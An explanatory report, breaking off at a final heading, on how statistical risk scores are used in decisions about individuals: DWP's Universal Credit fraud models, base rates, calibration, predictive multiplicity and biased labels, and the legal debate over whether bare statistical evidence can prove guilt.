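# Statistical prediction and human review in government decisions about individuals

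## How a prediction becomes a government decision

Many public authorities now run statistical models over their records of the people they pay, tax and police to decide whom to look at more closely. A model may pick out benefit claims for checking, or rate the risk that a person in police custody will offend again. More recently, officials have begun to use generative models, which produce text, to help with drafting. In most of these uses the system's output is a flag, a signal that a case deserves attention. But a flag can start a process that leads to a finding, an official conclusion about a particular person, such as that she committed fraud. A finding can result in a debt, a penalty or a prosecution.

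Most disputes about such systems concern three questions: what an output shows about the person it concerns, which procedures the law requires before an authority acts on it, and whether the officials who review outputs correct the errors in them.

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays Universal Credit, the country's main benefit for working-age people with a low income or none. In November, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department is testing an AI model to pick out claims for review. DWP says the model will only help select cases and that staff will make every decision. Researchers warn that the selection could put some claimants at a disadvantage.

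### From records to a flag

The reviews are part of Targeted Case Review, a programme DWP set up in 2022 to find incorrect Universal Credit claims. By March 2025 its agents had completed 1,149,940 reviews, according to DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025). In *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, counted 3,100 DWP staff on the programme in April 2024 and about 2,600 more at a contractor in January 2025. Even so, the agents cannot review every claim, so a person or a system has to choose which ones they review.

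At first, DWP chose claims for review without machine learning. The UC Programme Board's *Targeted Case Review* (2022), an internal progress paper, records that agents began with claims drawn at random and were about to try claims that matched a set of "risk rules". DWP planned to compare the two groups for errors and for money saved, "to find the most lucrative". A model is another way to select claims. In October 2025 DWP had four models in development. The National Audit Office described one as support for detecting and correcting fraud and error in Universal Credit claims, and this seems to be the model now under test.

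DWP has published more about an older model, which scores requests for advances, the early payments that new claimants can ask for while they wait for their first regular one. The official record, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, lists live claim data as the input and a probability of fraud as the output. To build such a model, analysts take past requests, each with recorded characteristics x and a recorded outcome Y (1 for fraud, 0 otherwise), and fit a formula that links the two. For a new request, the formula gives a score s(x), which estimates P(Y = 1 | x), the share of requests with similar records that are fraudulent. A score of 0.3 means that an estimated 30% of such requests are fraudulent. It doesn't show why they are fraudulent, or reflect anything in the new claimant's life that her record leaves out.

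A score may also be a poor estimate of the share of people with that score who have the outcome. A model is calibrated when the two match, so that about 10% of the people with a score of 10% turn out to have the outcome. A badly calibrated model can still rank people in the right order, which may be enough for choosing whom to check first. But the right order is not enough when an official reads a score of 0.3 as "a 30% chance".

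A system flags a case for staff to review when its score is above a set threshold, as *Good decision making*, an article in the barristers' magazine *Counsel*, explains for the advances model. If DWP set the threshold at 0.25, the claimant's request would go to a reviewer. At 0.35, she would probably get her money the same day. A lower threshold catches more fraud but also produces more false positives, people who are flagged although they do not have the property in question. A higher one produces more false negatives, people who have the property but are not flagged. How many of each to accept is a policy decision that statistics cannot determine, and it presumably also depends on how many staff are free to read the files.

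False negatives usually go undetected because nobody examines the cases that a model passes over. To find them, DWP also sends staff a random sample of low-risk requests. *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), DWP's fairness assessment, concludes from these reviews that the model is 2.9 times as effective as random selection at identifying fraudulent requests. It describes the comparison sample as low-risk and high-risk requests "in equal proportions", which perhaps means that DWP sampled both groups at the same rate. It cannot mean half of each, because the model could then be at most twice as effective as the comparison sample. The assessment also gives some idea of where false positives fall. The model referred claimants aged 55 to 65 at 2.8 times the rate for those aged 35 to 44, but staff refused payment on the older group's referrals at only 0.58 times the rate for the younger group's.

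DWP consistently counts a referral as correct when an official reviews the request and refuses to pay, but a refusal is far from proof that the claimant committed fraud. Trendall reported in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (2026) that, over three years, staff refused about 7,000 requests that the model had rated high-risk, saving less than £5 million. A model that predicted refusals perfectly would repeat every mistake that officials made when refusing requests.

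The base rate, the share of a whole population that has the property, also depends on how one defines the property. When DWP tested a random sample of cases for its 2024–25 statistics, 24% were incorrect, counting any error of 10p or more. Fraud looks much rarer. DWP put it at 2.2% in a written answer to an MP, UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), but its annual estimates measure money, so the share of claimants who commit fraud may be quite different. This matters because when the base rate is low, even a fairly accurate model can flag mostly people who have done nothing wrong.

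In 2024–25 the targeted reviews found errors in 20% of claims, a lower rate than in the random sample. DWP told the National Audit Office that the reviews aim at larger errors, which limits the comparison. That is reasonable, but it means the 20% figure cannot show whether the targeting works.

### From a flag to a penalty

In the same written answer, from October 2026, DWP told the MP that it does not use AI or machine learning "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". News of the review test came four weeks later. The two statements are compatible because a Targeted Case Review checks whether a claim is correct. *Targeted Case Review*, a guide from the Welfare Benefits Unit, an advice charity, notes that a claim "at risk of being incorrect" may pay too much or too little, or may involve fraud. However, DWP's denial covers only direct referrals, and a review can uncover evidence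 for a fraud case.

During the review, an agent asks the claimant for documents to verify her circumstances. DWP says that its agents support vulnerable people through this process. The campaign group Big Brother Watch says in *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk* that the demands come with minimal explanation, and that automation already helps select who receives them. Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026) interviewed 22 claimants for *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, the first empirical study of the reviews, and had significant doubts about whether the process can stay fair.

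The reviewer's decision may also depend on what she knows about the flag. In the advances process, DWP tries to guard against bias by withholding the score from the reviewer, not disclosing that a model made the referral, and mixing in control cases. An agent on a programme with "targeted" in its name has a stronger hint that the claim she is reviewing is suspect.

If the agent decides that something is wrong, DWP makes a finding, and the law sets how strong the evidence for it must be (the standard of proof). To find that a claimant was overpaid, DWP ordinarily needs to show only that this is more likely than not. A criminal court must be sure of guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and for fraud it also needs proof of what the claimant knew or intended, which an error in the amount does not provide.

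A case in Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman* (2026) shows how much the two conclusions can differ. DWP reviewed a 64-year-old woman's claim, looking at income from her lodger and the service charges on her flat, and demanded nearly £2,000. There is no indication that a model selected her for review. The Independent Case Examiner, a complaints body, then found that DWP had given her wrong advice about the service charges. DWP later opened two more reviews, although her doctor had warned it about the danger to her health.

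After finding an overpayment, DWP recovers it and, in cases it considers appropriate, seeks a penalty or a prosecution, according to *DWP's Targeted Case Review* by the charity Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG). But being flagged as a high fraud risk can have much the same effect as a penalty, before DWP has found anything wrong. *Risky business*, by Stevens in CPAG's bulletin, describes claimants who went without benefit for months after DWP flagged them. The MP Kate Osamor said that 29 of her constituents had contacted her about suspended payments.

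The last step is appeal. A claimant who disputes a decision must generally ask DWP to look at it again, which is called mandatory reconsideration, before she can go to an independent tribunal. DWP's *PIP administrative exercise for MM* sets out that order for a disability benefit, and Universal Credit generally follows it. For the advances model, DWP offers only the ordinary appeal against the official's decision, so a claimant cannot separately appeal the score that put her in the queue.

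### Rules, fitted models and text generators

Three kinds of system can feed such a process. The simplest applies fixed rules written by people, such as "refuse the claim if savings exceed the legal limit". The same entries always give the same result. Errors come from wrong data, faulty code, or a form with no place to record an important fact. The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* gives an example from a system that decided who should get a state-provided caregiver. An assessor recorded that an amputee had no foot problems, which was accurate only in a literal sense.

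A statistical model gets its rule from past cases. In *How do 'technical' design-choices made when building algorithmic decision-making tools*, Yeung and Harkens (2023) contrast machine learning with conventional statistics. In conventional statistics, a researcher starts with a hypothesis, such as that smoking causes lung cancer, and collects data to test it. In machine learning, the analyst starts with whatever data the organisation holds and uses an algorithm to search it for correlations, which do not show that one thing causes another. A shop can still use a correlation to advertise a certain toothpaste to people who buy a certain shampoo, because a wrong guess does almost no harm. Yeung and Harkens argue that ignoring causes is dangerous when public authorities make decisions about people's rights.

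The objection has much more force against an official who treats the correlation as a reason to believe something about the claimant than against a system that only selects cases. An auditor with limited time does not need to know why certain claims go wrong to check them first, and random selection would also trouble honest people. The objection still has some force against selection when the check is long or stops someone's payments.

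Chance affects statistical prediction in two ways. First, fitting the model to a different batch of past cases would have produced a somewhat different formula, and many fitting methods include random steps. Second, people with identical records still differ. If a well-calibrated model gives ten requests a fraud score of 0.3, about three will tend to be fraudulent, but the scores can't show which. Once built, the model will normally give the same record the same score every time.

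The textbook chapter further divides learned systems into those that imitate officials' past decisions and those that predict an outcome in the world. It adds that many systems of the second kind in effect imitate human decisions too, because only human judgement determines whether the outcome occurred. The advances model is close to being one of these if "fraud" in its training data means the same as "correct referral" in DWP's evaluation.

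A generative model, such as a large language model, also works by correlation, but between stretches of text. Its developers train it on a very large amount of writing to assign a probability to each possible next piece of text, given everything before it. To write, the system picks a likely piece, adds it to the text and repeats. Given a claimant's file, it may write "she did not declare her partner" because the file supports it, or because similar sentences often follow similar files. Further training makes false statements less common, but the probability of a wording is still not a measured probability that the claimant did what it describes. These systems also often choose at random among the likely pieces, so the same file can produce two different drafts.

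### Future conduct, present facts and past acts

*DWP accounts reveal algorithm used to stop Universal Credit payments*, by the legal charity Public Law Project, describes the advances model as predicting which cases are likely to be fraudulent "in the future". DWP's own record gives the output as the probability that a request is fraudulent now, which is a different claim, though easily confused with the first.

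"This claimant will stop reporting her earnings within a year" is a prediction of conduct. When the authority acts on it, there is no conduct to check yet. The claimant can still behave otherwise, and the authority's intervention may change what she does. Scores for the risk of reoffending are also predictions of conduct. "This claim is wrong today" is a guess about a present fact, and claims are sent for review so that someone can check whether it is true. "In March she deliberately hid her partner's income" is a finding about a past act. It concerns one event and one person's state of mind, and the authority must support it with evidence that meets the standard of proof.

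A score can be a good reason to review a claim without establishing what, if anything, the claimant did wrong. Lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether a high enough score could ever establish that by itself.

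## What a risk score says about one person

The probability that a flagged claimant committed fraud depends on both how good the model is and how common fraud is. Statisticians call the share of flagged claimants who committed fraud the predictive value. It is easy to confuse with the share of fraudulent claimants whom the model flags, but the two can differ greatly.

### How many flags are right

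Let π stand for the base rate of fraud, t for the share of fraudulent claims that the model flags, and f for the share of honest claims that it flags by mistake. Then a fraction tπ of all claims is fraudulent and flagged, and a fraction f(1 − π) is honest and flagged. The predictive value is the first fraction divided by the sum of the two, which is a case of Bayes' rule:

P(fraud | flag) = tπ / (tπ + f(1 − π))

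Suppose an authority runs a model over 100,000 claims, of which 2% are fraudulent. The model flags 80% of the 2,000 fraudulent claims, which is 1,600, and 5% of the 98,000 honest ones, which is 4,900. About three in four of the 6,500 flagged claims are honest, because honest claims are so common that even 5% of them outnumber all the fraudulent ones.

With a stricter threshold, the model might flag 40% of the fraudulent claims and 0.5% of the honest ones. That gives 800 correct flags and 490 false positives, so about 62% of the flags are right. The authority now misses 1,200 fraudulent claims instead of 400.

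Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, notes that people typically interpret the civil standard, "more likely than not", as a probability above 50%. Criminal courts generally avoid putting a number on "beyond reasonable doubt", but commentators often suggest 90% or 95%. On these readings, a flag from the first model falls short of both standards, and a flag from the second meets only the civil one. To reach 95% while still catching 40% of the fraud, the model could wrongly flag only about 42 of the 98,000 honest claimants. (Whether even that would be enough for a finding of guilt is a separate question.)

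The 62% is also an average over everyone above the threshold. If the model ranks claims well, the chance of fraud is below 62% for a claimant whose score barely reaches the threshold and above 62% for one with a very high score.

### One person, many groups

With the same error rates, a larger share of a model's flags are right when fraud is more common. If 10% of the claims were fraudulent, 64% of the first model's flags would be right instead of 25%. An authority that tests a model on claims that already looked suspicious and then runs it on all claims should therefore expect a lower predictive value than in the test.

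A claimant's estimated risk depends on which group the claimant is counted in. Suppose fraud occurs in 2% of all claims, 6% of claims by self-employed people, and 1% of claims by people who have always reported changes on time. A self-employed claimant who has always reported on time belongs to all three groups, and all three figures are correct. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach called the question of which group to use the problem of the reference class.

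Using the narrowest group, here self-employed people who report on time, doesn't reliably solve the problem, because each added detail leaves fewer people to count. Dawid gives the example of a man called Sam, whose risk of dying in the next 12 months we want to know. We can look at people of Sam's age and sex, then at those who also smoke and exercise as he does, and so on, until only Sam is left and there is no frequency to observe. Dawid sees little reason to expect the figure to stabilise along the way. Sometimes neither of two groups is narrower than the other. To estimate the risk that a student, Karl, will fail his statistics exam, we could use Karl's failure rate in his other exams or the other students' failure rate in statistics. The two will usually differ, and ideally we would combine them, but it is far from obvious how.

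Philosophers disagree about how serious this problem is. According to *Reviving Frequentism* (2021), Hájek argued in 2007 that virtually every interpretation of probability faces some version of it. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that it is not a problem, because probabilities are predictions of models and depend on how one describes the case. If so, there is no single correct figure to find. A benefit authority still faces a practical difficulty, because somebody has to choose the description. In a fitted model, the analyst does this by deciding which characteristics to include, and a different choice could move the same claimant across the threshold.

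### What calibration leaves open

A calibrated model can still fail to distinguish between individuals. If a model gave every claimant in the example above a score of 2%, it would be perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing whom to review.

Dawid makes the same point with weather forecasts. If it rains every other day, a forecaster who always gives a 50% chance of rain is calibrated, and so is one who gives 100% before every wet day and 0% before every dry one. We can tell them apart by checking only every second day, because the first forecaster still says 50% when it rains on all of those days or none of them.

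Dawid then strengthens the test by requiring forecasts to be calibrated on every subset of cases that one could select using the information available to the forecaster. Two forecasters who have the same information and both pass this test must, in the long run, give nearly the same forecasts. But this result holds only in the limit of an endless series of cases, so one could change the forecasts for any finite number of people and still pass. The test therefore can't be used to derive the one correct risk for each individual from group frequencies. No method is guaranteed to produce forecasts that pass it, either.

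The score also depends on the information used. With more information, people who all had a score of 40% would get different scores that average 40%. Imrey and Dawid (2015), in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*, show that we can't learn from the usual data how different those scores could be. They imagine two populations of offenders. In the first, everyone has a 60% chance of reoffending. In the second, 60% are certain to reoffend and 40% never will. If we pick two people at random from either population, the chance that both reoffend is 36%, that exactly one does is 48%, and that neither does is 16%. With only one outcome per person, even a larger sample can't distinguish the two populations. We would need to observe the same people repeatedly, as doctors can with migraines or epileptic seizures.

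The second population is the better comparison when the question is whether a claimant committed fraud last March. That question already has a definite answer, and a score of 0.6 reflects the uncertainty that remains after consulting the authority's records.

### The dispute over individual margins of error

Some psychologists have concluded that risk scores are of little use in individual cases because the scores are based on groups. In *Authors' reply*, Hart, Michie and Cooke (2007) asked how precisely tools built with data from known groups estimate an individual's risk, given that people use them for life-and-death decisions. In an article earlier that year, they had concluded that the estimates are extremely imprecise.

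One tool that Hart and his colleagues examined, the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, sorts offenders into nine categories. In the fifth, 35% of 116 offenders committed further violence. The researchers calculated a 95% confidence interval of 27% to 44% for the group, which is a standard way to express the uncertainty from a limited sample. For an individual in the group, they gave an interval of 3% to 91%, and they called the individual results "virtually meaningless".

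Both intervals come from a formula that the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed proportion, n is the number of people observed, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.35 and n = 116, the formula gives the group interval. For the individual interval, Hart and his colleagues kept p at 0.35 and set n to 1.

Mossman and Sellke replied in *Avoiding errors about 'margins of error'* (2007) that this makes the formula meaningless, because the 35% was estimated from a sample of n people, and a sample of one can only give 0% or 100%. Imrey and Dawid add that the formula fails even with a real sample of one. If the true risk is 20%, the supposed 95% interval contains it only 80% of the time.

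A card game imagined by Hart and his colleagues shows the error in their method. A player wins unless the dealer turns up a diamond, so the chance of winning is 75%, but their method gives an interval of 12% to 99% for a single deal. Mossman (2015), in *From Group Data to Useful Probabilities*, agrees that the player shouldn't be confident of winning. But the player knows the probability, because he knows that a quarter of the cards are diamonds, and is unsure only about the outcome. The interval would suit a player who knew nothing about decks of cards.

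Mossman mainly argues that people assess risks in order to decide what to do. He imagines two sisters who bet on pennies drawn from nine jars, with numbers copied from the nine risk categories. After 111 draws from the fourth jar, one sister thinks a ticket paying $1 if the next penny was minted in Denver is worth 17 cents. She knows only which jar that penny is in, but she would be foolish to ignore what she has learned about the jar.

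Imrey and Dawid do agree with Hart and his colleagues that a valid interval for a truly individual risk cannot exist without repeated data on that individual. The tools provide an "individualized" risk, which is the frequency of the outcome among people with similar recorded characteristics. Imrey and Dawid think this can still be a reasonable guide, and that predictions can bring large collective benefits without being very accurate for individuals. Dawid doubts that objective individual risks exist. He would judge someone who forecasts violence by prisoners up for parole on whether her forecasts match the outcomes over many cases.

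The critics of the individual intervals are right about the mathematics, and group figures can reasonably guide decisions such as whom to review. But an official can usually look at the claimant's file before deciding, whereas the sisters have to bet before they see the penny. Dawid says we should use more detailed information when we have it, rather than settle for a cruder average.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

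Even with the same data and characteristics, analysts can build models that are about equally accurate overall but give different predictions for the same person. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity.

Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, give an example with 100 people and two yes-or-no characteristics, with 25 people for each of the four possible combinations. The outcome occurs for everyone who has exactly one of the characteristics and for nobody else. A model that only adds up points for each characteristic can't represent "exactly one", so it has to get at least one of the four groups wrong. Four such models are equally good, and each is wrong about a different group. Any two of them disagree about 50 people, and for each of the 100 people, one model gives a different prediction from the other three.

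Marx and colleagues then measured the effect in real data on defendants scored by COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to assess the risk of reoffending. They fitted their own models to the data. A model only 1% less accurate than the best one gave a different prediction for over 17% of people, and the choice among such models affected the predictions for 44%. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues used more than two million small decision trees on a version of the same data and found conflicting predictions for about 52% of people (*Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, 2026).

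These figures count a person as affected even if only one model disagrees with the rest. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, used a more informative measure, the probability that two models trained on different random samples of the data agree about a person. It is 1 if all the models agree and about 0.5 if they split evenly. With 101 random forests, a common type of model, about half of the people in the COMPAS data scored below 0.7, meaning the models split roughly 80 to 20 or more evenly. Nearly a quarter scored about 0.5, so their predictions were effectively coin flips.

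The more accurate two models are, the fewer people they can disagree about. If they give different yes-or-no predictions for someone, one of them must be wrong, so they can't disagree about more people than the total number of errors they make. Two models that are each wrong about 30% of people could disagree about as many as 60%, but two that are each wrong about 2% could disagree about at most 4%. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) reports that higher-capacity medical models disagreed less because they were more accurate.

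*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) also found much more agreement between similarly accurate models than in the theoretical worst case. The study used data on about 17,500 releases to examine RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. Singh and Castillo propose that when the models disagree about a prisoner, the prisoner should get the lowest of the predicted risk levels. Frohnapfel and colleagues suggest measuring the disagreement for each person and involving a human when it is high.

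Some of the disagreement comes from turning scores into yes-or-no predictions. With a threshold of 0.5, scores of 0.49 and 0.51 give opposite predictions, although the two models almost agree. Larger differences between scores are easier to resolve. If one model gives a large group of people an average risk of 20% and another gives the same group 60%, the outcomes will show that at least one is wrong, and the analyst can correct it. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) uses this idea to show that, with a modest amount of data, two parties need not keep disagreeing substantially about many people. The paper does not claim that the resulting scores are the correct individual probabilities.

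### Who was caught

Models can also give a person similar scores and all be wrong, especially if they are trained on the same flawed records. A record of fraud exists only if someone looked for fraud, concluded that it had occurred and wrote that down.

Suppose two districts each receive 10,000 claims, of which 200 are fraudulent. Officials check a random half of the claims in the first district and a random tenth in the second, and they detect all the fraud in the claims they check. They will record about 100 cases in the first district and 20 in the second. If an analyst trains a model on these records and treats unchecked claims as honest, the model will rate claims in the first district as about five times as risky as claims in the second. Officials may then check even more claims in the first district and find even more fraud there. Testing the model's calibration on the same kind of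 records won't reveal the mistake, because the scores match what officials recorded.

Criminal justice data have similar problems. Some tools, including COMPAS, use new arrests as a substitute for new offences. Singh and Castillo object that an arrest is not a conviction, and that arrest rates often differ between demographic groups, so a model trained on arrests can reinforce existing bias. Returning to prison is also an imperfect measure. Courts can be slow, so some people finish one sentence and then return to prison for a crime they committed before it began.

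Singh and Castillo wrote an algorithm that applies the legal definition of reoffending to prison records, and they refined it with specialists until its labels matched the specialists' own. The algorithm corrects mistakes about timing, but it can't add crimes that nobody prosecuted. Pretrial data have another gap because a defendant whom a judge keeps in custody can't miss a court date, so nobody knows whether she would have missed one if released.

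Random checks like DWP's help, although officials still decide what counts as an error.

### How accurate the tools are

The simplest measure of accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct, but it is misleading when the outcome is rare. The first model in the fraud example classifies 94.7% of claims correctly, but a model that never flagged anyone would classify 98% correctly.

Researchers therefore often report the area under the curve, or AUC. Suppose we pick at random one person who had the outcome and one who did not. The AUC is the probability that the tool gave the first person the higher score, with ties counted as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means the tool ranks every pair correctly.

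Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, cite a systematic review of six tools, including COMPAS, that US courts use to decide whom to release before trial. The AUCs ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. This means that when a person who had the predicted outcome was paired with one who did not, the tools ranked the wrong person as riskier in 27 to 36 of every 100 pairs. Another review, of nine tools used in sentencing, found AUCs from 0.42, which is worse than chance, to 0.82, and from 0.57 to 0.75 in studies with more than 500 people. Very few validation studies reported calibration, so for many tools it is unclear whether about 30% of the people given a 30% risk go on to have the predicted outcome.

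We can use an AUC to estimate roughly how many flags are right if we assume that the scores of people with and without the outcome follow two bell curves of equal width. The first model in the fraud example would then have an AUC of about 0.96, much higher than those of the pretrial tools. A tool with an AUC of 0.70 that flagged 5% of honest claims would catch about 18% of fraudulent ones. With a base rate of 2%, about 7% of its flags would be right. That is three and a half times as good as choosing claims at random, so the tool could be useful for selecting claims to review, but a flag would be very weak evidence of fraud. With a base rate of 39%, the reoffending rate in the Catalan data, about 70% of the flags would be right.

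Most deployed tools use fairly simple statistics, and it is unclear whether better methods would improve these figures much. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found mixed evidence on whether machine learning predicts crime better than these do, and suggest that this may be because the tools use only a few characteristics, such as age and criminal history. Machine learning might predict better with more detailed data.

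The Fragile Families Challenge tested this idea in 2017. The sociologist Matthew Salganik and his colleagues used a study that had followed more than 4,000 American families since the birth of a child around 2000. They gave researchers nearly 13,000 variables, collected up to about the child's ninth birthday, and asked them to predict six outcomes when the child was 15. These included the child's school grades, the family's material hardship and whether the family had been evicted. The organisers kept some families' outcomes secret to test the predictions.

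In all, 160 teams took part, and many used machine learning. The organisers scored the predictions with a measure called R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predicting the average for everyone. The best predictions scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes, only slightly better than a simple model with four variables.

To find out why, Ian Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families and published their analysis in 2024. They distinguish two sources of error. Learning error occurs when a model fails to find the best rule for the available data, and more cases or better methods can reduce it. Irreducible error remains even with the best possible rule, because the data leave out things that affect the outcome, such as events after data collection.

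These results don't show how well fraud models can perform, because whether a benefit claim is correct today is a narrower question than how a child's life will go. Newer methods may also have less learning error than those of 2017.

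## Why a high probability may still not prove guilt

Suppose an authority had a fraud model so good that 95% of the people it flagged had committed fraud. On the usual numerical readings of "beyond reasonable doubt", a flag would then be enough to convict someone. Most of the lawyers and philosophers who have written about the question think that a court should still not convict anyone on the flag alone. Their argument runs as follows:

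1. A verdict against a person requires individualised evidence, which means evidence tied to what that person did.
2. The output of a statistical model is bare statistical evidence. It gives only the frequency of a property in a group to which the person belongs.
3. Therefore, the output of a statistical model cannot support a verdict against a person by itself.

The words "by itself" still allow statistics to support other evidence. Adams (2023), in *Bare Statistical Evidence and the Right to Security*, notes that the same figures seem unobjectionable when a plaintiff also presents an eyewitness.

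### The prison yard and the blue bus

The claim that a verdict requires individualised evidence rests largely on imagined cases. In the best-known one, 100 prisoners are exercising in a yard when 99 of them attack a guard. A camera records one prisoner standing against the wall, but the picture is too poor to show who it is. The state charges one of the 100, Jones, and its only evidence is that he was in the yard. The probability that he took part is 99%, yet most people who consider the case think the court should acquit him.

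Bolinger's *Explaining the Justificatory Asymmetry between Statistical & Individualized Evidence* contrasts the yard case with an attack by a single prisoner, identified by a witness who is right 85% of the time in such conditions. A conviction seems acceptable in this second case, although guilt is less probable than in the yard. Philosophers call this puzzle a proof paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* traces it to work by L. Jonathan Cohen in 1977, Charles Nesson in 1979 and Judith Jarvis Thomson in 1986.

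The paradox also arises in civil cases. A bus damages a car at night, and the driver cannot tell whose bus it was. The Blue Bus Company runs 80% of the buses in the city. That share is well above the 50% that people usually associate with the civil standard, but it seems wrong to make the company pay. If a witness who is right 80% of the time said the bus was blue, a verdict against the company would seem acceptable. Adams cites experiments in which large majorities of mock jurors would not find a company liable based on its share of the buses. Some people refuse even when they believe the company's bus did the damage.

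The bus case is modelled on *Smith v. Rapid Transit*, which the highest court of Massachusetts decided in 1945. Scholars added the 80% figure later. Betty Smith said that a bus had forced her car into a parked one at night. Her main evidence that the bus belonged to Rapid Transit was that no other company had a licence to run a bus line on that street. The trial judge did not let the jury decide the case, and the higher court agreed, holding that favourable mathematical chances were not enough without an "actual belief" in the minds of the tribunal. A court in Maine had taken a similar view in 1902, when it required a plaintiff to offer evidence "other than a majority of chances", as Gardiner recounts in *Legal Evidence and Knowledge*.

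*People v. Collins*, a 1968 California case, is often cited in the same debate, but its main problem was bad statistics. After a robbery in Los Angeles, witnesses described a blonde woman with a ponytail who left in a yellow car with a Black man who had a beard and a moustache. Janet and Malcolm Collins fitted the description. The prosecutor suggested a frequency for each feature, such as one in ten for a yellow car and one in a thousand for an interracial couple in a car, and multiplied them to get one in 12 million.

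The Supreme Court of California reversed Malcolm Collins's conviction. Nobody had measured the frequencies, and multiplying them assumed that the features were independent, although men with beards often have moustaches too. The court also showed that the figure would not have identified the couple even if it had been correct. Suppose the area had 12 million couples, each with a one in 12 million chance of fitting the description. We would expect one such couple on average, and the chance of exactly k such couples is close to 1/(e × k!), which gives 36.8% for none, 36.8% for exactly one and 26.4% for two or more. The witnesses had seen one such couple, which rules out none, so the chance that there was at least one other is 26.4/63.2, or about 42%.

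*Collins* doesn't settle whether a high probability can be enough to prove guilt, because the prosecutor's figures never established that the probability was high. The prison yard example does raise that question, because everyone agrees that its 99% figure is correct.

### What could tie evidence to a person

Individualised evidence relies on generalisations about groups, as statistical evidence does. A witness's identification, for example, is worth something only because people can generally recognise and remember what they saw. Chiao (2023), in *Algorithmic Decision-making, Statistical Evidence and the Rule of Law*, compares two bail hearings. In one, the judge follows a tool that weighs the arrested person's age, sex and alleged offence. In the other, the judge considers the person's demeanour, criminal record, lack of a steady job and drug use. The second judge is also generalising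 about people with those characteristics, and nobody has checked her generalisations against data. Ross, a philosopher sympathetic to statistical evidence, says the literature lacks a clear statement of what makes evidence statistical.

Defenders of the requirement therefore need another way to distinguish individualised evidence from statistical evidence. Thomson proposed that individualised evidence has an appropriate causal connection with the fact it is supposed to prove. If a witness saw a blue bus hit the car, the collision helped to cause her testimony, but it did nothing to cause the company's 80% share of the buses. Thomson argued that without such a connection, a correct verdict would be a matter of luck, and that it is unjust to hold someone liable on that basis.

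Chiao objects that statistics are often causally connected to what the defendant did. If Jones attacked the guard, he is one of the reasons the figure is 99 out of 100. If he had held back, it would have been 98. Thomson could reply that this is not an appropriate connection, but she would then have to say what makes a connection appropriate.

*Bare statistical evidence and the legitimacy of software-based judicial decisions* (Schmidt, Sesing-Wagenpfeil and Köhl, 2023) discusses another problem with her account, raised by the philosopher Martin Smith. If the bus was red, no blue bus caused the witness to say "blue", so the testimony was not individualised evidence. A court would therefore have to know what happened before it could tell whether the testimony was individualised evidence.

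David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher proposed a different test in 2012, which they call sensitivity. Evidence for a claim is sensitive if, had the claim been false, we probably would not have had the evidence or would not have believed the claim because of it. If Jones had not hit the guard, a witness would probably not have said that he did, but the figure would only have dropped from 99% to 98%, and we would have been just as ready to convict him. The test also explains why people tend to think you can't know your lottery ticket has lost just because the chance of winning is tiny, but can know it from reading the winning number in a newspaper, even if a misprint is as likely as winning was.

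However, Enoch and his colleagues do not think that courts should pursue knowledge for its own sake. For our children, they would choose a legal system that convicts fewer innocent people over one that convicts only on evidence that satisfies a philosophical test such as sensitivity. They object to convicting on bare statistics because of the incentives it creates. If being in the yard is enough for a conviction, a prisoner has no legal reason to stay out of the attack.

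This is a good reason, but its weight depends on how people behave. Chiao points out that many people know little about how courts treat evidence or don't expect to end up in one, and that most people have moral reasons not to attack others anyway. He also questions whether sensitivity is the right way to track the truth. Sensitivity concerns what would have happened in one case, but a court system handles many cases, and a method that fails the sensitivity test could still produce more correct verdicts overall.

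Smith's own account, from 2018, relies on "normic support". Evidence gives a claim this support if the claim being false despite the evidence would need more explanation than the claim and the evidence both being true. Suppose a clear video shows Jones hitting the guard. If he is innocent, there must be some explanation, such as somebody having tampered with the recording. If all we know is that 99 of the 100 prisoners took part, his innocence would need no special explanation, since one of them had to be innocent. Smith's test doesn't require the court to know the truth beforehand, which is why Schmidt and her colleagues prefer it to the accounts of Thomson and of Enoch and his colleagues.

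The account is most open to doubt because "normal" in this sense does not mean frequent. Witnesses make mistakes quite often, even if they are "normally" right. An innocent person loses the same years in prison whichever kind of evidence led to the conviction. Chiao thinks a court shows less regard for the defendant if it convicts because witnesses are normally right than if it relies on statistics that leave only a very small chance of innocence.

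DNA evidence is a further difficulty for Smith. In a "cold hit", the police find a suspect by searching a database for a profile that matches a trace from the crime scene, and there may be no other evidence against him. A coincidental match would be extremely unlikely, but it would need no special explanation, so Smith's account would rule out a conviction based on the match alone. Krauss, in *Against the Alleged Insufficiency of Statistical Evidence*, cites the legal scholar Andrea Roth's finding that American appeal courts have "uniformly rejected" the argument that a cold hit cannot be enough to convict. Smith accepts that his account conflicts with these convictions, and says this could be a reason either to criticise them or to look for a different account.

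### Knowledge, belief and the risk of error

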